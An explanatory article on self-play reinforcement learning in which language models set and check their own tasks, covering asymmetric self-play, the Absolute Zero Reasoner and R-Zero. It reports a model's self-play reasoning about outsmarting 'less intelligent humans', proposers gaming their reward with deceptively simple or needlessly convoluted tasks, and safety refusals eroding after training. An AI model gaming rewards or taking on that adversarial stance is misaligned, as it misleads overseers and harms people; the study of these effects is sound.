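# Self-play training in which language models set and check their own tasks

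## How a model can train on tasks it sets itself

Self-play training for language models is a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model invents its own exercises, attempts them, and learns from the results. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a rule scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. People usually supply the exercises and the answers. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups published systems in which the model supplies the exercises itself. Most used models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. The idea originated earlier, in robotics and control, where researchers also first saw it fail.

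### Rewards that a program can check

The newer systems build on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly documented language models, introduced the name. Earlier training commonly scored outputs with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces this with a verification function, which is ordinary code that decides whether an answer is correct. In *Tulu 3*, the function returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The training objective also subtracted a penalty that grew as the model moved away from its starting point. The model's working could take any form, since only the result earned the reward.

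Someone still had to collect the tasks. The *Tulu 3* set held 29,946 of them: 7,473 school-level word problems from the GSM8K collection, 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program could test. Training on them raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K's test problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH's. When the developers added a reward model's scores to the verified reward, the results were noisier and GSM8K performance was lower than with the verified reward alone.

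According to *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on evolving training problems automatically, a test suite is the typical check for programming tasks. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model for mathematics and code. DeepSeek's central choice was to reward the model for reaching correct answers rather than teach it to follow reasoning examples that people had selected, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) describes.

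### What a group of attempts teaches

DeepSeek trained its model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company had first developed for an earlier mathematics model. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt *i* with reward *r<sub>i</sub>* receives an "advantage", which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives for right-or-wrong rewards as

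$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where *r̄* is the mean reward of all the attempts in the group and *σ* is the standard deviation of those rewards. A positive advantage makes the words of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Take eight attempts, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Successes out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
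|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none occurred | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none occurred |

When every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, each reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero. The denominator is zero as well, so programmers add a small constant to it, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, and the advantage comes out as exactly zero. The model has spent eight attempts and the comparison teaches it nothing. At most, the penalty term pulls it back toward its starting point. (The figures in the table divide by eight when averaging the squared deviations. Code that divides by seven gives +2.47 and −0.35 for the single success.)

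Zero successes are also ambiguous, because the task may be slightly too hard, far too hard or impossible to solve, or its answer key may be wrong. This ambiguity matters much more when a model has written the tasks than when careful people have.

A single success in eight gets the largest advantage in the table, because the standard deviation is small when nearly all attempts have the same result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias with a trade-off. One proposal is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, but then tasks with only a few correct answers count for less, and those may be the most instructive. In the example, the lone success has an advantage of 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it, compared with 1 and 0.5 for a success in the evenly split group.

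Whether a task is useful therefore depends on the model and can change as it trains. A model that solves a problem in only some of its eight attempts today may solve it in all eight next week, and from then on the problem no longer helps it learn. *Tulu 3* hints at the same effect under PPO, an older algorithm that trains an additional network to estimate the expected reward. It reports that the 70-billion-parameter model scored 93.5% on GSM8K both before and after RLVR, and suggests that the model was probably already close to the ceiling.

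Researchers often report progress as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. Suppose the four rows of the table are four test problems. The model's expected pass@1 is (0 + 1/8 + 4/8 + 8/8) / 4, or about 41%. With eight attempts at each problem, it solves three of the four, so pass@8 is 75%. Now suppose training makes the model solve the second and third problems every time, but it still never solves the first. Pass@1 rises to 75%, while pass@8 stays at 75%. The model has become far more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but it has not solved any new ones. Readers who see only pass@1 cannot tell whether a model has become more reliable or learned to solve new problems.

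### Why do without human-written tasks

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue for training models without tasks supplied by people. With RLVR, experts no longer have to write out reasoning for the model to imitate, but they still have to assemble questions and answers, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that they can keep up as models improve. Developers of the strongest model also have no stronger model for it to imitate. Zhao and colleagues add that a system that had surpassed human intelligence might learn little from human tasks.

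The argument from labour is stronger than the last point, which concerns what Zhao and colleagues call a "hypothetical future". Training runs on today's small models provide no direct evidence about that future. The GRPO arithmetic gives another reason, which already applies. As the model learns, a fixed collection of tasks produces fewer groups with mixed results, whereas a source of tasks that follows the model's ability could keep producing them. "Without human data" refers only to the exercises and answers in this stage of training. The model has already learned language, mathematics and programming from an enormous amount of human writing.

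In each round of training, a proposer invents a task, a solver attempts it, usually several times, and a verifier decides which attempts are right. The solver's reward depends on the verifier's decision, and the proposer's reward usually depends on how well the solver did. Zhao and colleagues, for example, reward the proposer for tasks that the solver manages sometimes but not always. The algorithm then updates the model, and the loop repeats. One language model can act as both proposer and solver under different instructions, or two copies can take one role each. Papers also call the proposer a challenger, a conjecturer or a bug injector, and the solver an executor, a reasoner or a fixer.

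The systems differ mainly in what determines the right answer. A Python interpreter can run a program and return its output. The model can answer the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. It can also write a checking function or a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with an expected one. An existing software project comes with its own test suite, and in formal mathematics a proof checker can check every step of a proof. An interpreter's output for a given program stays the same as the model changes, but the model's most common answer can change. If most of the model's answers share a mistake, training rewards that mistake.

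### Alice and Bob

In self-play on games such as Go or backgammon, the rules determine who has won, and both players face the same kind of problem. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) gave the two sides different jobs and removed the contest for an external reward. Schmidhuber had proposed a broader version of the idea in 2013, called PowerPlay, in which a problem solver continually searches for the simplest problem it cannot yet solve.

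In the 2017 scheme two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling one agent, such as a figure in a maze or a simulated swimming worm. A policy is the rule that picks the next action from the current situation. Alice acts for a while and then stops. In the "repeat" version the environment returns to its initial state and Bob must reach the state where Alice stopped. In the "reverse" version Bob starts where Alice stopped and must bring everything back to how it was. Bob's reward is minus the time he takes, and Alice's is

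$$R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A)$$

where *t<sub>A</sub>* is the number of steps Alice took, *t<sub>B</sub>* the number Bob took, and *γ* a scaling constant. If Bob fails, *t<sub>B</sub>* counts as all the time that remained in the episode.

In the maze experiments, an episode lasts at most 80 steps. If Alice stops after 10 steps and Bob then needs 25, Alice receives a reward of 15*γ*. If Bob needs only 8, Alice receives nothing. If Bob fails, *t<sub>B</sub>* is set to the remaining 70 steps and Alice receives 60*γ*. If Alice had taken 30 steps before Bob failed, the reward would have been only 20*γ*. Alice therefore receives the most reward for the shortest tasks that Bob cannot yet do, which should be just beyond his current ability.

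Sukhbaatar and colleagues showed that this is enough in an idealised environment that has finitely many states and predictable transitions and is perfectly reversible or resettable. Suppose neither Alice nor Bob can improve while the other stays the same. Alice's reward must then be zero, because a positive reward would mean that Bob was slower than Alice on some task and could do better. Bob must also be taking the quickest route between any two states, because otherwise Alice could earn a reward by setting a task on which he was slow.

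The experimental results were encouraging but less clear-cut. In a maze with a light switch, a key and a door, Alice at first touched nothing, then set tasks with one object, and later with two and three. In a simple corridor, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at the start but held him back later, because he never saw a long journey. On two simulated control problems, self-play learned about as fast as two established exploration methods, or faster, and reached a similar level of reward. These comparisons counted only the episodes spent on the final task, not the self-play episodes. The benefit also depended on how closely self-play resembled the final task. In the maze, the final task required Bob to turn the light on. When the light was off at the start of only 30% of self-play episodes, the reverse version worked well, but the repeat version did poorly because repeating Alice's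 moves seldom gave Bob practice at turning the light on.

### How Alice got stuck

The proof assumes that each side can find any improvement, however different from its current behaviour, but real training makes small adjustments. Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledged that Alice's reward encourages her to find the single hardest task for Bob, not to cover the range of hard tasks. In the swimming task, Alice developed a preferred direction, and Bob mostly learned to swim that way. The researchers suggested training several Alices and forcing them to differ.

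Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, reported a more serious failure. Alice started at a goal in a G-shaped maze and moved away from it, and Bob had to return to it. Bob learned faster than he did with random starting points, but then he stopped improving and never learned to reach the goal from more than 40% of the possible starting points.

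They gave two reasons. The first is that Alice chose movements from a bell-shaped distribution with one peak, a common choice when actions are continuous, and such a policy tends to settle on one direction. The 2017 original had used a short list of discrete actions, which allows a policy to favour several at once. The second reason is the reward formula. Bob sometimes improved faster than Alice, and once he could return from everywhere she went in less time than she had taken to get there, *t<sub>B</sub>* − *t<sub>A</sub>* was negative and her reward was zero. Small changes to her route still earned zero, so the reward didn't show which changes would help, which is the same problem as in GRPO but affects the proposer.

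To isolate the effect, Florensa and colleagues built an artificial Bob who could return from anywhere within a fixed radius of the goal. Within ten rounds, Alice had settled on one small patch just outside that circle. When they enlarged the circle, Alice stayed where she was and earned no reward. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had answered a similar criticism from Held and others by saying that it relied on a sudden jump in Bob's ability relative to Alice's, which they thought unlikely in practice. That reply has some force against the experiment with the artificial Bob, whose radius the researchers enlarged themselves, but less against the maze result, where Bob was learning in the ordinary way. However, Florensa and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, in a setting the original work had not tried.

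Their own method did not use a learned proposer. It took short random walks from earlier starting points and kept the points from which the agent reached the goal between 10% and 90% of the time. These are the tasks on which a group of attempts would include both successes and failures.

### From movements to text

Alice could set a task only by carrying it out. Sukhbaatar and colleagues called this a limitation, but explained that it let them avoid the problems of generating tasks, communicating them and keeping them suitably difficult. It also made checking easy. In the repeat version, Alice proved that the task was possible by doing it, and comparing Bob's final state with hers showed whether he had done it.

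Language models removed the limitation. Zhao and colleagues observe that a language model can state a task and write its solution in the same medium, so a proposer can pose an algebra problem or a programming exercise as easily as it can answer one, without solving it first. But writing a task does not show that it can be done. The model may pose an equation with no solution, leave out a condition, or attach a wrong answer to a sound question. Unless something outside the model computes the answer, the proposer has to supply a way to check it along with the task.

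## Absolute Zero: the model writes programs and a Python interpreter supplies the answers

If a language model writes a program and chooses an input, a Python interpreter can compute the correct output, even when the model could not have predicted it. Zhao and colleagues used this to build the Absolute Zero Reasoner, which they released in May 2025. One model writes short programs, Python runs them, and the same model then practises working out the program, input or output, whichever its instructions leave out.

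### One program, three kinds of task

Every task comes from a triplet: a program *p*, an input *i* and the output *o* = *p*(*i*). Consider this small program:

```python
def f(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total -= 1
    return total
```

Suppose the proposer writes a program that adds up the even numbers in a list and subtracts 1 for every odd number. If the proposer chooses the input [4, 7, 10], Python returns 4 − 1 + 10 = 13, which completes the triplet of program, input and output.

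In a deduction task, the solver receives the program and the input and must predict the output, 13. It cannot run the code, so it has to work through the loop step by step in text.

In an abduction task, the solver receives the program and the output, and must find an input that produces 13. A list of even numbers always has an even total, so the input needs at least one odd number. One valid answer is [14, 1]. The verifier accepts it even though it isn't the original input, because the verifier runs the program on the solver's answer and compares only the outputs. Zhao and colleagues found that responses to abduction tasks lengthened the most during training, as the model tried one input after another.

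In an induction task, the solver has to write the program. Here the proposer starts from a program that already exists, and writes a set of new inputs and a short message about what the program does. Python computes the outputs. The solver receives the message and half of the input-output pairs, and the verifier tests its program on the pairs it has not seen. In the example that Zhao and colleagues print, the proposer writes ten inputs and the solver sees five. A shorter set for the program above might be:

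| Input | Output | Shown to the solver |
|---|---|---|
| [2] | 2 | yes |
| [1] | −1 | yes |
| [6, 1] | 5 | yes |
| [5] | −1 | no |
| [3, 3] | −2 | no |
| [8, 9, 2] | 9 | no |

A solver might guess that the program adds even numbers and subtracts odd ones. That rule fits all three visible pairs, but it gives −5 for [5], so the verifier rejects it. The hidden pairs also let the verifier reject a program that memorises the visible ones. The task includes a message because infinitely many programs fit any short list of examples, and a hint such as "subtract one for every odd number" would show which rule is intended. Nothing checks that the message describes the program correctly.

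### A training step

Before training begins, the model fills a buffer, a store of past tasks, with triplets it generates. The researchers gave it one starting program, a function that returns its input unchanged, and they state that the model could have started without it.

For each new deduction or abduction task, the proposer receives six past triplets, drawn at random from the buffer, and an instruction to write something different from them. For an induction task it receives one stored program. Python then puts the proposal through three checks:

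1. The program must run on the proposed input without an error and return a value.
2. It must not use any module on a list of banned ones. The list includes `subprocess` and `os.environ`, which give a program access to the computer around it, and `random` and `datetime`, which make its output unpredictable.
3. It must return the same output when Python runs it twice.

The third check only approximately tests whether a program gives the same output every time. Running the program twice takes little compute, but it can miss differences that rarely appear. In the code in Zhao and colleagues' paper, both runs also take place in the same Python session, so a program whose output varies only between sessions can pass.

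Every valid task enters the buffer, whatever reward the proposer gets for it. The solver then attempts the new tasks, along with older ones from the buffer if the proposer has produced too few valid tasks to fill the batch. Python checks the solver's answers, and a single update trains the model in both roles. A batch holds 64 responses for each combination of role and task type, for a total of 384, and the published settings list 500 steps.

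### What each response earns

To judge how hard a new task is, the system has the current model attempt it eight times. If *s* is the solve rate, the share of those attempts that Python accepts, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer's reward is 0.875 if the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts, 0.5 if it succeeds in four and 0.125 if it succeeds in seven. The reward is zero if the solver always fails, so the proposer has no reason to set impossible tasks. In the 2017 scheme of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, by contrast, the proposer, Alice, earned the most when the solver, Bob, failed.

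Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as highest for tasks of moderate difficulty, on which the solver occasionally succeeds. Read literally, the formula favours the hardest task that the solver can do at all. But eight attempts give only a rough estimate, and this changes what pays best on average. Suppose the solver has a true probability *q* of solving a task, and its attempts are independent. It then fails all eight times with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>8</sup>, and the proposer's expected reward is

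$$1 - q - (1-q)^8$$

| True probability of solving the task | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.53 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The proposer therefore gets the highest average reward for a task that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. A task with a 5% chance of success would bring a high reward if at least one of the eight attempts succeeded, but all eight fail two times out of three, and the proposer then gets nothing.

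The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a badly formatted one. A proposal that fails any of Python's checks counts as badly formatted and also earns −1. A valid but useless task earns 0.

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. The Absolute Zero Reasoner trains on one attempt per task, apart from the eight that measure difficulty, and compares responses across tasks. It uses GRPO's advantage formula but computes the mean and standard deviation over all responses that share a role and task type. With two roles and three task types, this gives six baselines. If half the deduction answers in a batch are right and the other half are wrong but well formatted, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1.

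Separate baselines matter because the two roles have different reward ranges. The proposer's reward can never exceed 0.875, and a useful task may receive only 0.5. If the proposer shared a baseline with a strong solver, that 0.5 could fall below the average, and training would discourage a good proposal. As a side effect, the method still reinforces correct answers to a task the solver always gets right, because they score above the average deduction answer. Under GRPO, such a task produces no update.

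### What the interpreter does not check

The interpreter determines what a program returns, but it can't be used to check whether the program is worth studying or whether the solver reached its answer by sound reasoning. The examples that Zhao and colleagues print include cases of both problems.

In one abduction proposal, the model describes an intricate puzzle about rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list, but the program it then writes uses only the list's length. Any list of 20 items produces the printed output. The solver still has to work out the number 20, but this is a much simpler puzzle than the one the model described, and most of the surrounding code is irrelevant to it.

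One of the printed solutions has the opposite fault, reaching a correct program through faulty reasoning. The task is to write a program that sorts a list and computes a weighted sum. The model miscalculates the examples, treats the given outputs as possibly wrong, and forces the arithmetic to come out at 20. Near the end it changes two correct outputs to wrong ones. These errors don't affect the reward, which depends only on the submitted program.

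Zhao and colleagues also found that the proposer's programs became more complex and more varied during training, although the reward was not based on either quality. In the induction tasks, they compared each original program with the solver's reconstruction of it. The originals scored 0.27 higher on average on a measure of how hard code is to follow, and the researchers concluded that the proposer often makes code more convoluted than its function requires. The difference is small, but it makes sense that the originals scored higher, since programs that are harder to follow lower the solve rate and so raise the proposer's reward.

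### The scores of May 2025

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems, all written by people. The overall score is the mean of the programming average and the mathematics average. Absolute Zero training raised the overall score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code, from 40.2 to 50.4. Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best competing model trained on curated tasks, used 57,000 of them and scored 48.6.

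That comparison mixes two starting points, because Open-Reasoner-Zero began from the plain Qwen2.5-7B rather than the coder model. When Zhao and colleagues trained the plain model with their method, it scored 46.8, which is 1.8 points below Open-Reasoner-Zero. Among models that began from the coder version, the best rival scored 44.3, about six points below theirs. The fairest reading is that self-set tasks were competitive with curated ones at this size, and that the ranking depended heavily on the starting model.

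The gain in mathematics is more surprising, because training included no mathematics problems as such. The coder model's mathematics average rose 15.2 points, from 23.9 to 39.1. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with an average gain of 0.65 points for models trained on curated programming tasks, but most of those models started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 and had less room to improve. The two that started from the coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than the Absolute Zero Reasoner. Three of the four rival models trained on mathematics scored higher on mathematics than either 7B version of the Absolute Zero Reasoner.

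| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.1 | 50.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

(The averages for Qwen2.5-14B come from applying the same formula to its published scores. For the 7B and 14B coder models, the paper's text gives gains of 10.2 and 13.2, which match the averages, while one of its tables prints 10.5 and 13.5.)

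Zhao and colleagues infer from the three coder models that larger models gain more. The plain models support a weaker version of this claim, gaining 7.0 points at 7B and 8.0 at 14B. Before training, the 14B coder model scored 20.2 in mathematics, below the 7B coder model's 23.9. A larger model of the same family is unlikely to know less mathematics, so the starting scores probably depend partly on something else, such as how readily the model presents an answer in the form the test expects. If so, part of the gain comes from learning to use that form. Llama-3.1-8B gained the least, and a rival method trained on 8,500 curated problems raised its score slightly more, to 20.5.

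Some of the tests are small. Each year's set for AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so one problem changes the AIME score by 3.3 points and the overall average by nearly 0.3. On the 2024 set, the coder model went from solving two problems to solving six, which raised its score from 6.7 to 20.0. An overall lead of 1.8 points is equivalent to six or seven AIME problems.

Each model also gave one answer per problem, always choosing the most likely next word. Pass@1 scores like these don't show whether the model can solve new problems. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) investigates that question with the 3B and 7B coder models. R-Zero's developers reran the Absolute Zero Reasoner as a baseline for their later self-play system.

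### How much the trained proposer adds

To find out which parts of the system matter, Zhao and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained the plain 7B model.

| Version | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| No past tasks as examples | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
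| Proposer not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Training the proposer added only 1.4 of the model's 7.0 points of progress, even though the proposer's reward for suitably difficult tasks is the most distinctive idea in the system. Showing the proposer six past tasks and asking for something different added 3.0 points. Zhao and colleagues concede that proposer training may not be the most critical component for now, and they suspect that learning two jobs at once causes some interference.

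The untrained proposer was the current model, which was improving as a solver, so its proposals could still change during training. The experiment shows the value of rewarding the proposer directly, but it does not show how a frozen copy of the original model would have done in that role. The difference of 1.4 points corresponds to about five AIME problems, too few to establish the exact size of the effect.

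The task types complement one another. Training on deduction alone produced half of the total gain. Adding abduction raised the score by 0.5 points, and adding induction raised it by another 3.0. Most of the differences are in mathematics. The programming averages of the five trained versions are within 1 point of one another.

### Additions that did not help

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues describe several ideas they tried and dropped. One was a fourth kind of task, in which the proposer writes a program that crashes and the solver predicts the type of error. It used more computation and did not noticeably change the results.

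The researchers also tried to make tasks grow harder automatically by asking the proposer to build new programs out of one to three earlier ones. The model often wrote a new function that called an old one and returned its result unchanged, which met the requirement but added no difficulty. A rule against returning the old result could block that shortcut, but the researchers left it for later work.

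The researchers also gave the proposer extra rewards for complex programs and for programs that differed from the examples in its prompt. Neither reward made a significant difference. The choice of examples mattered more. When the system favoured recent tasks, the researchers saw signs of collapse, so they went back to drawing examples at random from the whole buffer.

When the researchers filled the initial buffer with human-written programs from LeetCode, a popular source of programming exercises, the model started out better at programming but levelled off at about the same level as before. Its mathematics scores were lower than with programs it had written itself.

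Zhao and colleagues tried to clean up the proposer's programs, which often contained comments explaining the code and sometimes contained variables that gave away the answer. Removing the comments made tasks harder, as intended, but performance dropped significantly. They suggest that comments are the proposer's only way to pass hints to the solver, and that hints make some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. Removing the variables also reduced performance, so the researchers kept them. They offer two explanations. The programs were cleaned after the proposer had finished, so it was rewarded for a slightly different task from the one it had written. The solver may also learn something from reasoning toward an answer it can already see. As a result, some of the practice tasks had visible answers, and the solve rate alone does not show which ones.

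### What "zero data" leaves out

Zhao and colleagues advertise the method as reasoning with "zero data", which is accurate for the reinforcement learning stage they compare. The Absolute Zero Reasoner used no curated tasks in that stage, while the competing models were trained on between 2,000 and 484,000. All of the models had been pretrained, so pretraining gave none of them an advantage.

The phrase is misleading about where the model's ability comes from. The model writes its own starting tasks before the first training update, so it must already know how to program. How much it knows affects how much it gains. The 7B coder model gained 10.2 points, compared with 7.0 for the plain 7B model.

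The instructions also contain a good deal of teaching experience. They call for programs that make the solver track values through several transformations, and they list trees, heaps, graphs, recursion, dynamic programming and backtracking as suggestions, which are the topics of an algorithms course. People also chose the three task types, and they decided which additions to keep partly by looking at scores on human-written benchmarks, so those problems influenced the design even though the model never trained on them.

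The interpreter applies the rules of Python, which are precise and entirely human-made. Because they give every valid program a definite answer, the loop can run without an answer key. They also limit the loop to tasks that can be written as short programs whose output never varies, so the proposer can't use the interpreter to check a historical claim or the quality of an essay.

### Safety after self-play

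At step 132 of the run on Llama-3.1-8B, the model planned a new task with the stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment". They report several such passages from the Llama model, print this one, and recommend oversight and further research.

The passage is less strange in context, because the model was acting as proposer and its instructions asked for a program that a "test subject" would find hard to work out, as in an IQ test. The talk of outsmarting people exaggerates that assignment. A single sample also doesn't show how often such passages occur, whether the Llama model would have written them under the same instructions before any self-play, or whether the model behaved differently when given other work.

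Better evidence came later in 2025, when *Your Agent May Misevolve*, by Shao, Ren and colleagues, compared four released Absolute Zero models with the Qwen models they were trained from. The researchers gave each model harmful requests without trying to get around its safeguards. The requests came from HarmBench (400), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (more than 21,000), and other language models judged whether each response was safe. The researchers also gave the two coder models the 160 requests for malicious software in RedCode-Gen and counted refusals.

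| Starting model | HarmBench, safe | HEx-PHI, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | RedCode-Gen, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

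Scores fell after self-play in all 14 comparisons. A few of the declines are small enough that they could individually be chance, such as the 2.7-point drop on HEx-PHI, which represents eight requests. On SALAD-Bench, where the results cover thousands of requests, every model lost between 5.7 and 9.4 points. The largest change was in requests for malicious software, where the 7B coder model refused 50 of 160 before self-play and one afterwards.

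Shao and colleagues also ran the training themselves for 200 steps on the plain and coder 7B models, and tested both on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, which makes it less likely that the released models' results were due to chance and suggests that the effect accumulates with training.

The tasks contained nothing harmful. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is often shallow and wears away as a model learns something else. Two features of the Absolute Zero Reasoner fit that explanation. A solver that declined to answer would lose points on any task, and the training omits the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

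Comparing models before and after self-play cannot alone show that the self-set tasks caused the decline in safety, since reinforcement learning on curated puzzles would also reward answering every time. The starting models already gave unsafe responses to between a fifth and nearly half of the requests on the three general tests, so these results do not show how a carefully safeguarded commercial model would change. Some of the decline may come from competence, because a model that writes more coherent answers will also write more usable harmful ones. Competence explains the software results less well, since those count refusals. All four models came from the Qwen family, so the measurements neither confirm nor refute the worry about Llama.

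Shao and colleagues added a short round of safety training after self-play to try to reverse the loss of safety. On HarmBench, this raised the plain 7B model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%. Self-play had reduced the number of safe responses, out of 400, by 18, and the safety training increased it by 13.

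## R-Zero: the model's majority vote serves as the answer key

Python cannot check the answer to a question written in ordinary words unless someone first turns the question into a program. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) needs no interpreter because it treats the model's most common answer as the right one. A group from Tencent's AI laboratory in Seattle and three American universities published it in August 2025. They restricted their main experiments to mathematics, where answers are objective and a program can count how many of them agree. They revised the paper for the ICLR conference in 2026, and some of its numbers changed.

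### One iteration of the loop

R-Zero begins with two copies of the same base model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them separately. (The Absolute Zero Reasoner used one model for both roles.) Each iteration has four stages:

1. The solver stays frozen while the proposer learns. The proposer writes questions, the solver answers each one ten times, and GRPO trains the proposer on a reward computed from those answers.
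2. The proposer stays frozen and writes 8,000 new questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although no outside source has confirmed it.
3. A filter keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.
4. GRPO trains the solver on the remaining questions, with a reward of 1 for matching the pseudo-label and 0 for anything else.

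The next iteration starts from the updated models. The main results cover three iterations.

The proposer's reward depends on the agreement rate *p*, the share of the ten answers that match the most common one:

$$r_{\text{uncertainty}} = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

| Votes for the most common answer | Reward | Kept for training the solver |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | yes |
| 4 or 6 | 0.8 | yes |
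| 3 or 7 | 0.6 | yes |
| 2 or 8 | 0.4 | no |
| 1 or 9 | 0.2 | no |
| 10 | 0 | no |

A penalty for similar questions reduces this reward. R-Zero sorts each batch of questions into clusters using BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences two texts share. It then subtracts each cluster's share of the batch from the reward of every question in that cluster. If 20 questions in a batch of 100 resemble one another, each of them loses 0.2, while a question unlike any other loses 0.01. The reward cannot fall below zero, and a badly formatted question gets zero.

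Huang and colleagues support the peak at one half with an earlier theoretical result. If the solver earns its reward with probability *p*, the distance between its current policy and an optimal one is at least *p*(1 − *p*)/(2*β*²), where *β* is a constant that controls how much variety training preserves. This lower bound is largest when *p* is 0.5. R-Zero's solver earns its reward by agreeing with its own majority, so the "optimal" policy always gives the majority answer. The bound therefore describes how much the solver could still learn about agreeing with itself, which teaches it mathematics only where the majority is right.

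### An ambiguous question earns the full reward

Suppose the proposer asks, "How many even numbers are there between 10 and 20?" The solver answers 6 if it includes both endpoints and 4 if it excludes them. If its ten answers split five and five, the agreement rate is one half, so the question earns the maximum reward of 1, minus the small similarity penalty, and the filter keeps it. Whichever answer wins the tie becomes the label. Training then teaches the solver, which could already do the arithmetic, to read "between" in that one way.

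A good question can earn the same reward. If five of ten answers to a hard problem are right and the other five are wrong in different ways, the agreement rate is also one half, and the label is correct. If five answers share one mistake, four are right and one is something else, the reward is again 1, but the label is wrong. When the solver later trains on that question, its correct answers receive negative advantages.

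Huang and colleagues regard the filter as quality control, because low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or badly posed. The filter works when a question is so unclear that the ten answers are nearly all different, since the most common answer gets only one or two votes. It fails when a question has two natural readings, because the answers can split between them and give one enough votes to pass. The filter's upper limit also removes questions with eight or more matching answers, whose labels have the most support. GRPO would learn little from those questions, but without them, every question in the training set has a label that differs from at least three of the ten answers.

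How often a majority vote is wrong depends on the subject, and voting can be very unreliable when the subject is difficult for the model. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a self-play system for questions about video, can compute the true answer by running code, so votes can be checked against it. Across 7,420 groups of eight answers, a majority vote would have chosen the wrong option 52.5% of the time. In 26.3% of the groups, at least one answer was right but lost the vote. In 14.8%, all eight answers were the same wrong option. R-Zero's filter would discard those unanimous groups, and error rates for video may not carry over to mathematics.

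### Results after three iterations

Huang and colleagues tested four base models on seven sets of mathematics problems. Two of the models were from the Qwen3 family and two were from OctoThinker, a series made by further training Llama 3.1. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each final answer matched the official one. The column for the untrained proposer gives comparison results for a solver trained on questions from a proposer that had received no reinforcement learning.

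| Starting model | Before | Untrained proposer | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.58 | 44.36 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 6.49 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.18 | 51.87 | 53.39 | 53.84 | 54.69 | 5.51 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 27.76 | 28.20 | 29.32 | 2.68 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 37.80 | 38.23 | 38.52 | 2.11 |

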